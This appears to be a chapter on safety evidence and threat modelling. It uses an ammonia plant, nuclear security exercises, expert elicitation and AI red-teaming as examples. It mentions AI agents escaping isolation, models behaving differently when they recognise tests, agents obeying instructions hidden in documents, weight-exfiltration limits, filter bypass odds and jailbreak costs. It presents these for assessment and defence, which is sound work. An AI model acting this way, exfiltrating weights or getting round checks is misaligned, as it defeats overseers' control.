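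Giddings and Mangano also had to check that cosmic rays would reach the stars with enough energy. A strong magnetic field can reduce a particle's energy as it approaches, so they looked for white dwarfs with weak fields. They did not rely on the prediction that tiny black holes evaporate almost immediately. Most physicists believed it, but nobody had observed it, and the safety argument was stronger if it held even when the prediction was wrong.

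The original collider argument assumed that the Earth would stop whatever cosmic rays created. Once critics identified that assumption, physicists could look for places where it was more likely to hold. Boeing could similarly have recreated all the effects of a false sensor reading in the simulator. The collider argument still depends on physicists' calculations about black holes and stars, and those may be wrong. It also deals with one kind of danger at a time, so other hypothetical particles needed their own arguments.

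### Design evidence for an AI model

Developers write the software around a language model and decide what the model can reach. They can examine those decisions before release, even though no natural process has tested language models over billions of years and nobody can see how a model works just by reading its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training.

Consider again the company that lets an AI agent help with its research and worries that the agent will send secret code to outsiders. Some evidence sets a limit on what the agent can do, whatever it tries. Other evidence describes how it has behaved so far, or what researchers have found inside it:

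| Evidence | Type | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware caps the data leaving the building | Limit | Small files fit under the cap |
| The agent has no tool for sending messages | Limit | A tool that runs code may be able to send them anyway |
| The agent runs on an isolated computer | Limit, if the isolation works | The software may contain a flaw, or staff may set it up wrongly |
| A second program blocks suspicious output | Description of how often it succeeds | The agent or a user may find output that it misses |
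| The agent refused harmful requests in tests | Description | It may behave differently in use |
| Researchers found no sign of deception inside the model | Description | They may have looked for the wrong thing |

A hardware cap can be strong evidence because it does not depend on the agent's intentions or intelligence. If the model's weights take up one terabyte and the network equipment lets out at most one gigabyte a day, copying the weights out would take 1,000 days. Even compressed to a quarter of their size, they would take 250 days. Staff could measure the real figures and test the cap by trying to exceed it. The cap would do little to protect the secret code, which might fit into a few megabytes.

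Software isolation is less certain, because a more capable model may be better at finding flaws in it. Evidence that the isolation contained one model may therefore not apply to the next, so the company should test it with the new model's abilities in mind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

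Safeguards that block harmful requests or outputs usually reduce each attempt's chance of success without limiting the number of attempts. If a filter catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better. Closing an account after three blocked requests would reduce the number of attempts, but the company would have to assume that attackers cannot easily open new accounts.

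Interpretability research tries to work out what the activity inside a model represents. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document that describes the model and its safety tests, reported internal patterns linked to the model's recognition that a situation might be a test. When researchers suppressed those patterns, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This cast doubt on the assumption that the model would behave as well in ordinary use as it did in tests, which many other results depend on. The finding did not set a limit on what the model could do.

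Interpretability findings are more useful for challenging an assumption than for proving that a model is safe. If researchers find a pattern linked to deception, they have a reason to investigate. Finding no such pattern is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because it may represent deception in a way that their methods do not detect. They can test how far to trust a negative result by training a model to be deceptive and checking whether the same methods detect the deception.

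The company should also revisit its register whenever it gives the agent new abilities. It might find that the agent sometimes follows instructions hidden in documents, which might seem harmless while the agent can only write summaries for the staff. If the company later lets the agent send email, the same behaviour could leak the code, even though the model hasn't changed.

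## Structured expert judgement

No test done before the ammonia plant opens can show how often a driver will pull away with the arm still attached, or how likely a tired operator is to ignore the third false alarm of the night. Analysts usually ask someone who has worked at similar plants to estimate these. That person may well be right, but a reviewer who sees only the answer can't tell how unsure the expert was, what evidence the expert used, or whether a more senior colleague had spoken first.

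Structured expert judgement uses a fixed protocol instead of a conversation with experts. Analysts decide in advance whom to ask, how to word the questions, how the experts should express uncertainty and how to combine the answers. They also record the reasons behind each estimate.

### Structure and numbers

Experts can judge the structure of a threat model or the numbers that go into it. Rosqvist (2003), in *On the use of expert judgement in the qualification of risk assessment*, treats these as separate tasks.

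Suppose two experts accept the earlier figures for the unloading arm, which comes loose once in five years, and the emergency valve, which fails one time in 100. The first expert thinks the two failures are unrelated, so both happen together once in 500 years. The second thinks that one loose arm in ten is due to a truck driving off, which always wrecks the valve as well:

0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.022 per year, or about once in 46 years

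Averaging the two experts' rates gives one long release in about 84 years. Neither expert believes that figure, and averaging obscures what they disagree about. An engineer might settle their disagreement in an afternoon by checking whether a departing truck would pull on the valve.

Analysts should first ask experts about the structure of the threat model, such as whether a step is necessary, whether an attacker could go around it, and whether one cause could defeat two barriers. If the experts still disagree, the analysts can calculate and report the risk under each version of the structure. Murray and colleagues also build their scenarios before estimating any numbers, and argue that doing so is valuable even if nobody quantifies the scenarios.

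Researchers designed the protocols below mainly to collect numbers. An expert given a form with ten blanks will probably fill in only those ten, even if the threat model should include an eleventh item.

### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons given for the extreme ones, and the experts answer again. This continues for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but experts may still move their answers towards the middle because they don't want to be outliers.

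The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi with a live discussion and only two rounds of estimates. Its name gives the steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate.
2. Discuss: the experts see one another's estimates and talk through the differences with a facilitator.
3. Estimate: each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. Aggregate: the analysts combine the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

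For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Letting them choose the confidence level is meant to reduce the errors people make when asked for a range at a preset level, such as 90%.

Experts may give ranges with different levels of confidence, so analysts have to convert them to a common level before comparing them. Suppose one expert thinks an operator would miss an alarm 30% of the time, gives a range of 20% to 50%, and is 60% confident in it. To turn this into a 90% range, analysts can multiply the distance from the estimate to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives a range of 15% to 60%. This is only a rule of thumb, because the expert might have chosen different limits if asked for a 90% range.

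The last step can go wrong if analysts average the limits of the experts' ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the limits gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range but contains no value that either considered likely. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a distribution that covers both ranges, which better describes their disagreement.

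### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, requires analysts to find out which experts are good at estimating, whereas Delphi and IDEA do not. Experts answer the questions of interest and a set of calibration questions from their own field. They don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analysts do, or soon will. Analysts use each expert's calibration answers to decide how much weight that expert gets.

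Experts usually give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for each question. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, the truth should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, in each of the two middle intervals 45% of the time, and above the 95th percentile 5% of the time.

The calibration score measures how well the expert's record fits that pattern. With *N* questions, let *p* be the expected share of answers in each interval and *s* the observed share. The mismatch is

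2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by luck. Analysts approximate it using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means a close fit, and a score near 0 means luck is a poor explanation for the mismatch. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, prefer the term "statistical accuracy" because engineers tend to think "calibration" means adjusting the experts' answers, as one would adjust a thermometer.

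An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so there is also an information score. It compares the expert's distribution with a background distribution, such as one that treats every value on the scale as equally likely. If *r* is the share of the scale that an interval covers, the score for a question is

Σ p ln(p/r)

and the analysts average it over the questions. Narrow ranges score higher.

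Suppose two experts, Alice and Ben, answer ten questions about ammonia terminals. Each answer is a percentage, such as the share of emergency valves in a national survey that closed within ten seconds. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity each expert's ranges divide the scale in the same proportions for every question.

| | Alice | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Typical 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile | 20%, 50%, 80% | 45%, 50%, 55% |
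| True answers in each of the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Share of the weight | 98% | 2% |

Eight of the ten true answers fell inside Alice's ranges, and four fell inside Ben's. Ben's information score is almost eight times as high as Alice's, but her calibration score is about 460 times as high as his. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, so Alice gets nearly all the weight. Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it, which would probably exclude Ben. They then average the experts' distributions using these weights.

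Real experts differ even more. Across 33 studies, Colson and Cooke report that the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. Of the 530 experts in the later review by Cooke and colleagues, about three quarters did badly enough to fail a statistical test of calibration at the usual 5% level.

### Do performance weights help?

Analysts seldom learn the right answers to the real questions, which is why they consult experts, so researchers test a weighted panel by cross-validation. They set the weights with some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest.

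Colson and Cooke used 80% of each study's calibration questions to set the weights. On the remaining questions, the performance-weighted combination scored higher than an equally weighted one in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weighting scored higher in 42. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would do at least that well by chance about twice in ten million tries.

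"Scored higher" here refers to the product of calibration and information. Performance weights had a lower average calibration score on the test questions than equal weights (0.43 versus 0.54), but their ranges were narrow enough to make the product higher. Cooke and colleagues consider the loss in calibration modest, since even a perfectly calibrated expert would average only 0.5. A safety assessor, however, may care more about ranges that are too narrow than about ranges that are too wide, and could reasonably choose equal weights on the same evidence.

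Cooke devised the method and co-wrote both reviews, so he has an interest in the result. Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights, and tested them on the missing question. Performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found that it had a significant advantage across 28 studies, but found no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40.

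Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If a researcher removes one tail, the first expert looks better and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast for tails falls to 32%, and the researcher then tests it on the removed tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the forecast for heads to 32%.

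The objection is sound, but the example also shows how much the weights can depend on one question. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 16 calibration questions, the weights were recalculated using different subsets of 13 questions. Seven of the 20 experts received no weight with some subsets and all the weight with others. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but cannot show that one panel's weights are reliable.

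Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts might be noise, caused by fatigue or an unlucky choice of questions. They shuffled the answers within each panel to create imaginary experts, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Some experts are better calibrated than others, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of panels may consist of experts who are equally good or equally bad.

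The evidence is clearer against averaging experts' best guesses. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, but the average of their medians was 533. When analysts combined the experts' full distributions, the median was close to 200 whether they weighted the experts equally or by performance. Across 570 such predictions, the typical error from averaging the medians was 1.46 times the error from combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error with performance weights. Asking experts for ranges is therefore worthwhile even if the decision needs only one number.

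Performance weights depend on good calibration questions. A panel on ammonia terminals could draw these from valve tests, inspection records and accident statistics from other plants. A panel estimating how many criminals would use a new AI model to write ransomware might draw them from recent police figures, but skill at estimating past crime may not carry over to a tool that no criminal has used yet.

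### The elicitation for NUREG-1150

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced a similar lack of data in NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of the risk of severe accidents at five nuclear power plants. Engineers had plenty of data on pumps and valves, but nobody had watched a molten core break through a reactor vessel, and the analysts needed to estimate how much pressure this would put on the containment building. Critics said an earlier draft relied on too narrow a group of experts and recorded their reasoning poorly, so the commission's contractors set up a more formal process.

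The analysts first selected the questions that mattered most to the total risk and that existing data and models could not settle. For each group of questions, they recruited a panel from national laboratories, universities, consulting firms and industry. Specialists in probability trained the panel members to express uncertainty as a distribution and warned them about common errors such as overconfidence.

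Staff then presented the questions, the available evidence and a suggested way of breaking each question into parts, which the experts didn't have to use. Each expert studied the question independently, ran calculations if necessary and chose their own way of answering it, and the panel met again to discuss the results. An interviewer trained in probability and someone who knew the subject then met with each expert separately. The analysts assembled each expert's partial answers into a full distribution, asked the expert to check it, and averaged the distributions with equal weights. They then used a computer to draw roughly 200 sets of values for each plant from the averaged distributions to see how the uncertainty affected the total risk. Spreading the draws across each distribution kept the number of runs small.

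This remains a good example to follow for a threat model without incidents because the experts could disagree about structure as well as numbers. An expert who thought the staff had left out a way for pressure to build up could add it. The experts also had time to work through a question instead of giving a first impression.

The process was expensive, however, and it did not score experts against known answers, as Cooke's method does. A reader can follow an expert's reasoning in detail but can't tell whether that expert's 90% ranges usually contain the truth. In the 1990s, the commission worked with the European Union on further nuclear studies that did use Cooke's method. One, on how a radioactive plume spreads, had 23 calibration questions.

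### SaferAI's cyber study

SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, applied these ideas to cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, which ranged from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a state stealing secrets. Each model estimates yearly damage from four factors:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

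For each step of an attack, such as getting into the network and then moving through it, the experts estimated the chance that an attacker would succeed, given success at the step before. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

After setting baseline values for attacks without AI, the modellers asked experts how the values would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular task from one of two benchmarks. The benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on real software flaws. For example, an expert might have to judge how many more criminals would attempt ransomware attacks if an AI model could solve a puzzle that took the fastest human team several hours.

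Structured expert judgement takes a lot of work. One model of ransomware attacks on small companies needed each expert to give 50 estimates, with a range and a reason for each. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists approached agreed to take part in a two-round IDEA study of that model. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, led the discussion between the rounds.

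The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark task got harder. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%, while an estimate of how many people might take up ransomware has no such limit. Estimating total damage means multiplying these factors, so disagreements about quantities can compound. If one expert's estimates of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage per attack are each three times another's, their totals differ by a factor of 27, even if they agree on the probability of every step of the attack.

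The researchers could not calculate Cooke's scores because they had no questions with known answers. Instead, they checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they respected their colleagues' judgement. For individual experts, the correlation between distance from the average and width of range ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly did. As Murray and colleagues point out, the whole group could still be far from the truth. One expert estimated that AI would leave a risk factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently after overlooking the baseline. An analyst could catch this kind of mistake by querying any answer that implies AI makes an attacker worse off.

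Nine models would have needed thousands of estimates, so the researchers also simulated experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, using five descriptions of specialists with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If their estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, the total would be about 3% (0.3³) of the human figure. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

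The simulated experts agreed more than the humans did, which is unsurprising because all five were versions of the same model. They also sometimes predicted that an AI model able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, although they had been told that it could solve all the easier tasks too. One cybersecurity expert checked their estimates for implausible values, but this would not catch a bias that left each value looking reasonable.

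In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and say they published them so that others could identify where they disagree. That advice seems right, because a two-round study with human experts covered only one of the nine models. The comparison of factors is more useful, as it suggests that more data on how many people attempt attacks, and how often, would reduce the uncertainty more than another test of hacking skill.

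The structure of the models received less scrutiny than the numbers. Four specialists helped choose the scenarios and one expert reviewed each baseline model, while nine experts estimated the effect of AI on the ransomware model. The structure also relies on some strong simplifications. It assumes that an attack succeeds only if every listed step succeeds, so careful estimates of a step will not help if an AI model lets attackers skip it. It also uses benchmarks of technical hacking as proxies for skills they do not measure, such as deceiving an employee.

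### Forecasts of biological risk

Experts also disagree about whether AI models make biological weapons more likely. In 2025, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They then estimated how that probability would change if AI reached various capabilities.

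The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory experiments. For a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% with safeguards against misuse of AI models and a legal requirement for DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

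Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. These participants were wrong by at least five years about a capability that researchers could test directly, and no such test can check the 1.5% estimate.

Together, the two findings do not establish that the experts now believe the risk is 1.5%. Those who expected the capability in the 2030s may have answered with other advances from that period in mind. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, conducted after o3 had matched the virology team. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again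 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the participants were different and the definition was slightly broader, but it suggests that forecasters did not treat the risk as having risen fivefold.

The middle half of the panel's estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A decision-maker who sees only the median would not know that a quarter of the experts considered the risk at least 60 times lower.

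The same survey included a question with an answer. A non-profit called Active Site was running a randomised trial of whether mid-2025 AI models helped novices with laboratory work, and the forecasters predicted how many novices would complete three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
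| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and that this was one trial.

In the first study, AI did well on a written test sooner than experts had predicted, but in the second, it helped people with laboratory work less than experts had predicted. An assessor can't correct both errors by raising or lowering every estimate. It may be better to ask experts separately what information a model can provide and what a person can do with it.

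### How much a panel's agreement is worth

Experts who have read the same papers may make the same mistakes. If each pair of experts' errors has a correlation of ρ, and all the experts are otherwise equally good, averaging *n* of them reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine experts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.8 independent experts. Adding another 91 would raise that number only to about two. Analysts rarely know the correlation, but they can ask each expert to list the evidence behind an estimate before the discussion begins. If seven of the nine rely on the same report, the panel's estimate mostly reflects that report, and checking it would be more useful than recruiting a tenth expert.

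A deeper objection is that nobody is an expert in something that has never happened. Breaking a scenario into steps partly solves this problem, since a chemist who has never seen a terrorist attack may still know how often a reaction fails. But the expertise has to match the step. Virologists know how hard an experiment is for virologists, but the question in the trial was about novices. A teacher who runs introductory laboratory courses might have been a better choice.

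For some steps in a threat model, nobody has the relevant expertise. Calibration questions can show that a person's 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time, but not that the person can tell an annual risk of 0.3% from one of 0.03%. By the rule of three, ruling out the higher figure would take about 1,000 years of complete records with no incident. For such a step, analysts should report a wide range and check whether the decision changes within it. If it does, they need a better barrier or a different kind of evidence, because asking people again would mostly produce the same opinions.

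Experts can also come to agree during the process without learning much. When Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the result of the trial and showed them one another's forecasts, the estimates of risk moved closer together. The trial result was new evidence and a better reason to revise an estimate than other people's forecasts, but the survey did not separate the two effects. Of the 65 people who answered again, 30 left their estimate of the outbreak risk unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it.

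Analysts can distinguish experts who learned something new from those who moved toward the group by keeping the first-round estimates and asking everyone who changes an answer to say why. An expert at the ammonia plant might write, "I hadn't realised the valve is bolted to the arm." That reason affects the structure of the threat model, so the analysts should check it and redraw the fault tree before they ask for more estimates. If the expert writes only that everyone else had a lower figure, the analysts should report the original estimate alongside the new one.

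## Red-team results

When experts disagree about whether an intruder could reach the ammonia plant's control room and open the valves, a red team can test it. The team takes on an adversary's goal, such as causing a release, and looks for a way to achieve it, but stops before doing real damage.

People use the term "red teaming" loosely, and it overlaps with several narrower kinds of test. In a penetration test, specialists look for weaknesses they can exploit in an agreed part of a system, such as the plant's computer network. In adversary emulation, testers copy the known methods of a particular attacker, such as a gang that has broken into other plants. A capability evaluation tests only what an AI model can do, so it needs no defender. A red team chooses its own route, so it might ignore the network and try the front gate.

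### How much a failed attack proves

Suppose the plant's manager claims that no intruder can reach the control room. If the red team gets there, the claim is false. If the team fails, it may have missed a way in, so the failure supports the claim only to the extent that the team would have succeeded if a path existed.

Let *p* be the probability, before the exercise, that a path exists, and let *d* be the team's chance of finding it if it does. After the team fails, Bayes' theorem gives

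P(path exists | team failed) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

An assessor who starts at 0.5 and sends in a team with a 60% chance of finding a path ends up at

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29

A weaker team, with a 20% chance, leaves the assessor at

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

The weaker team's failed attack hardly changes the probability. The assessor would need a team with about a 95% chance of success for one failed attack to lower the probability to 5%.

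Using more red teams helps if they fail for unrelated reasons. If a second, independent team with a 60% chance of finding an existing attack path also finds none, the probability that one exists drops from 0.29 to about 0.14. But if "60%" means that both teams always find the same six kinds of path out of ten and never find the other four, the second team only repeats the first team's work, and the probability stays at 0.29.

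Assessors seldom know *d*, but they can estimate it by leaving some known weaknesses in place, under supervision, and counting how many the team finds. If the team finds six out of ten, the best estimate is 60%, but with so few weaknesses the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. Over that interval, the probability that a path remains ranges from 0.11 to 0.43. The estimate also applies only to weaknesses similar to the known ones used in the test.

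A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one, but the assessor should still check how the team got in. If the manager had lent the team a master key, the result shows only that someone with a key could get in. A success also doesn't show how likely anyone is to try. Repairing the weakness does not make the manager's original claim credible again, because if the team found one path quickly, the assessor has reason to expect others.

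### The design basis threat

Nuclear power plants in the United States have tested their defences with mock attacks for decades. Real attacks are too rare to show what a plant should prepare for, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the adversary a plant must be able to stop. This definition, called the design basis threat, specifies the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics. The published version describes several well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons and help from an insider, but the exact numbers are secret.

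The design basis threat is less severe than the worst possible attack. It leaves out attacks from the air, and a 1967 rule, written with Cuba in mind, excuses plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". The NRC added a vehicle bomb after two incidents in 1993, including the World Trade Center bombing. In April 2003, in response to the September 11 attacks, it increased the number of attackers, the range of weapons and the size of the bomb.

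*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how the NRC had arrived at the 2003 version. The NRC's threat specialists had very little intelligence about nuclear plants, so they worked from attacks on other targets. They asked which groups had used a given weapon, how often, in what kind of country and how well guarded the target was. They based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells. GAO considered this process generally logical and well defined.

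It was more critical of what happened next. In January 2003, while still analysing the intelligence, the specialists sent a draft to the nuclear industry and others. The industry's trade association objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, partly because some sites lacked the land to keep a large one far enough away. It also objected to several weapons, one of which would have cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against. The specialists then cut the bomb to the size the association had proposed and dropped some of the weapons.

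NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis. GAO replied that the intelligence had not changed and that the process made it look as if the industry had influenced the assessment, though GAO did not establish that it had.

The NRC's commissioners then removed two more weapons that their specialists had recommended including. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner thought these weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that their use had become more likely but wanted to know whether a private security force could reasonably defend against them. The commissioners had not agreed on criteria for either judgement.

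GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider what is reasonable to ask of private guards. But the finished document combined an estimate of what attackers might do with a decision about what plants should pay for, so a reader who finds a weapon missing cannot tell whether the NRC thought it unlikely or too expensive to defend against. If the NRC kept one list of plausible weapons and another of weapons plants must defend against, readers could compare them to see which risks somebody else has to deal with.

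The Congressional Research Service (2008) reports that Congress ordered the NRC to consider 12 factors when revising the threat, including large explosive devices and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of a plant. A 2007 rule explicitly added cyberattacks, bombs carried by boat, and attackers who are willing to die. The NRC also assigned the first evaluation of the industry's comments to a branch other than the one that assesses threats. GAO now lists its recommendations as implemented, including the one on explicit criteria. The new rule clarifies that "enemy" refers to attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out, but GAO's summary mentions no criteria for weighing cost.

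### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC's inspectors study a plant's defences, rehearse attacks on a model of the site, and design scenarios around its likely weak points with help from US special forces. A mock adversary force carries out the attack with simulated weapons while a second set of guards continues to protect the plant. The attackers win if they reach and simulate destroying enough safety equipment that its loss would damage the reactor core or the spent fuel.

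According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, the defence was effective in 30 of 33 exercises in 2025, marginal in one and ineffective in two. These figures include one fuel facility. In a marginal exercise, the attackers destroy some but not all of the equipment they need to destroy.

These figures describe the industry better than they describe any one plant. An inspection in 2025 normally included two exercises. A plant that would lose 78% of such attacks still has about a 5% chance of winning both (0.22 × 0.22), so two wins rule out very little. However, the inspectors choose difficult scenarios, so a win is stronger evidence than it would be against an attack chosen at random.

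Other features of the exercises made them easier for the defenders. Plants had 8 to 12 weeks' notice of the date, and in three inspections that GAO's staff watched, the attacks began soon after the start of an agreed period. During a safety check before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have revealed the targets to the guards. At another inspection, guards could see the attackers getting into position. Exercises also ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, so they might never test the inner defence of a plant with a strong outer one.

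When test conditions favour the defenders, a successful attack is stronger evidence that the defences are inadequate, and a failed attack is weaker evidence that they work. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, says that mock attackers defeated 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, although the plants had strengthened their security beforehand. The plants' everyday defences were presumably weaker than the ones tested.

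Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and his article attacks a decision the NRC's commissioners made in April 2026. The commission's secretary, Safford (2026), records in *Staff Requirements* that plants will have a larger role in designing the scenarios. After the current three-year cycle of inspections, the NRC is to observe a single exercise run by the plant. The NRC says the new process makes better use of the plants' resources. Lyman recalls that a former Navy SEAL who led the tests in the 1990s called a similar proposal "meaningless".

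The disagreement is about the value of *d* in the formula. A plant's own staff know its weaknesses better than visiting inspectors do, so they could design a harder attack, but they also have a reason not to. If the change cut the attackers' chance of finding a weakness from 60% to 20%, a successful defence would lower the probability of a weakness from 0.5 to 0.44 instead of 0.29. The NRC could measure the effect on *d* by running some exercises of its own at the same plants and comparing the results.

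### Testing the defences or the threat model

In one inspection that GAO observed, guards left their outdoor posts and moved indoors during two of the simulated attacks. They had counted as many attackers as the design basis threat allowed and apparently concluded that no more were coming. The posts they left covered a hole the attackers had made in the perimeter. In a real attack, the guards would not have known the maximum number of attackers.

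The NRC required immediate improvements, and the plant told GAO that it spent $37 million on security over the next six months. In a second inspection, the NRC concluded that the plant had adequately defended itself. But the attackers still had to keep to the design basis threat, so the exercise could not show whether the NRC had assumed the right number of attackers.

A mock attack of this kind tests the defences and takes the threat model for granted. To test the threat model, the organisers have to let the attackers depart from it:

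| What the attackers may do | If they succeed | If they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the threat model describes | The defences cannot reliably stop the expected adversary | The defences may be good enough for that adversary |
| Bring more people or better weapons | Safety depends on the assumed limit, which needs strong evidence | The plant has some margin if the limit is wrong |
| Choose their own goal and method | The threat model may lack a scenario | This team found no missing scenario |

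A red team that must stay within the threat model cannot find an attack path outside it (*d* is zero), so its failure to find one is not evidence that none exists. GAO reached the same conclusion about the plants, saying their ability to withstand an attack was "essentially limited to how similar such an attack would be to the DBT".

The September 11 attacks are an extreme example of a threat that red-team exercises can miss. Lyman writes that before 2001 the main worries were vehicle bombs and armed ground assaults. A plant's guards could have won every mock ground assault without showing whether the plant could withstand a hijacked aircraft.

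By 2006 the NRC had approved exercises that went beyond the design basis threat, but only for plants that volunteered and had clearly defeated their first two mock attacks. These exercises would show how much margin the strongest plants have, but it would be at least as useful to know how much the weaker ones have.

Even a red team that may choose its own method has to obey the law and avoid hurting anyone, so it cannot crash an aircraft into a reactor or threaten a guard's family. Assessors should list the attacks the rules forbid and examine them by other means, since the team's failure is no evidence of whether those attacks would work.

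### Failed attacks on AI models

Red teams for AI models usually try to make a model help with something it should refuse, or test whether an AI agent misbehaves when it has the opportunity. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the same asymmetry as at the ammonia plant. A tester who gets a model to do something dangerous has shown that it can do at least that much, but if the tester fails, a better one might still succeed.

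For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that a failed attempt by testers could in principle be reassuring, provided the testers are better than any real attacker. Testers can have some advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose much of that advantage if someone steals the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a state, so a failed attempt may be good evidence about amateurs but poor evidence about states.

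Evaluations cannot prove an upper limit on what a model can do. But if a strong red team tries to elicit a capability and fails, that can still considerably lower the probability that the model has it. This may be enough for some decisions, but only if readers know how hard the team tried.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports tests of four models by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that get a model to comply with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field, such as biological or cyber threats. It tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts on each model. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost for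 those models above $14,200.

By the rule of three, 1,500 failures mean that at most about 0.2% of similar attacks would work on the two stronger models. But all the attacks combined publicly documented methods, and FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". The result is fairly good evidence of how the models would hold up against someone with a few hundred dollars and an internet connection, but weak evidence of how they would hold up against a well-funded group that invents its own methods.

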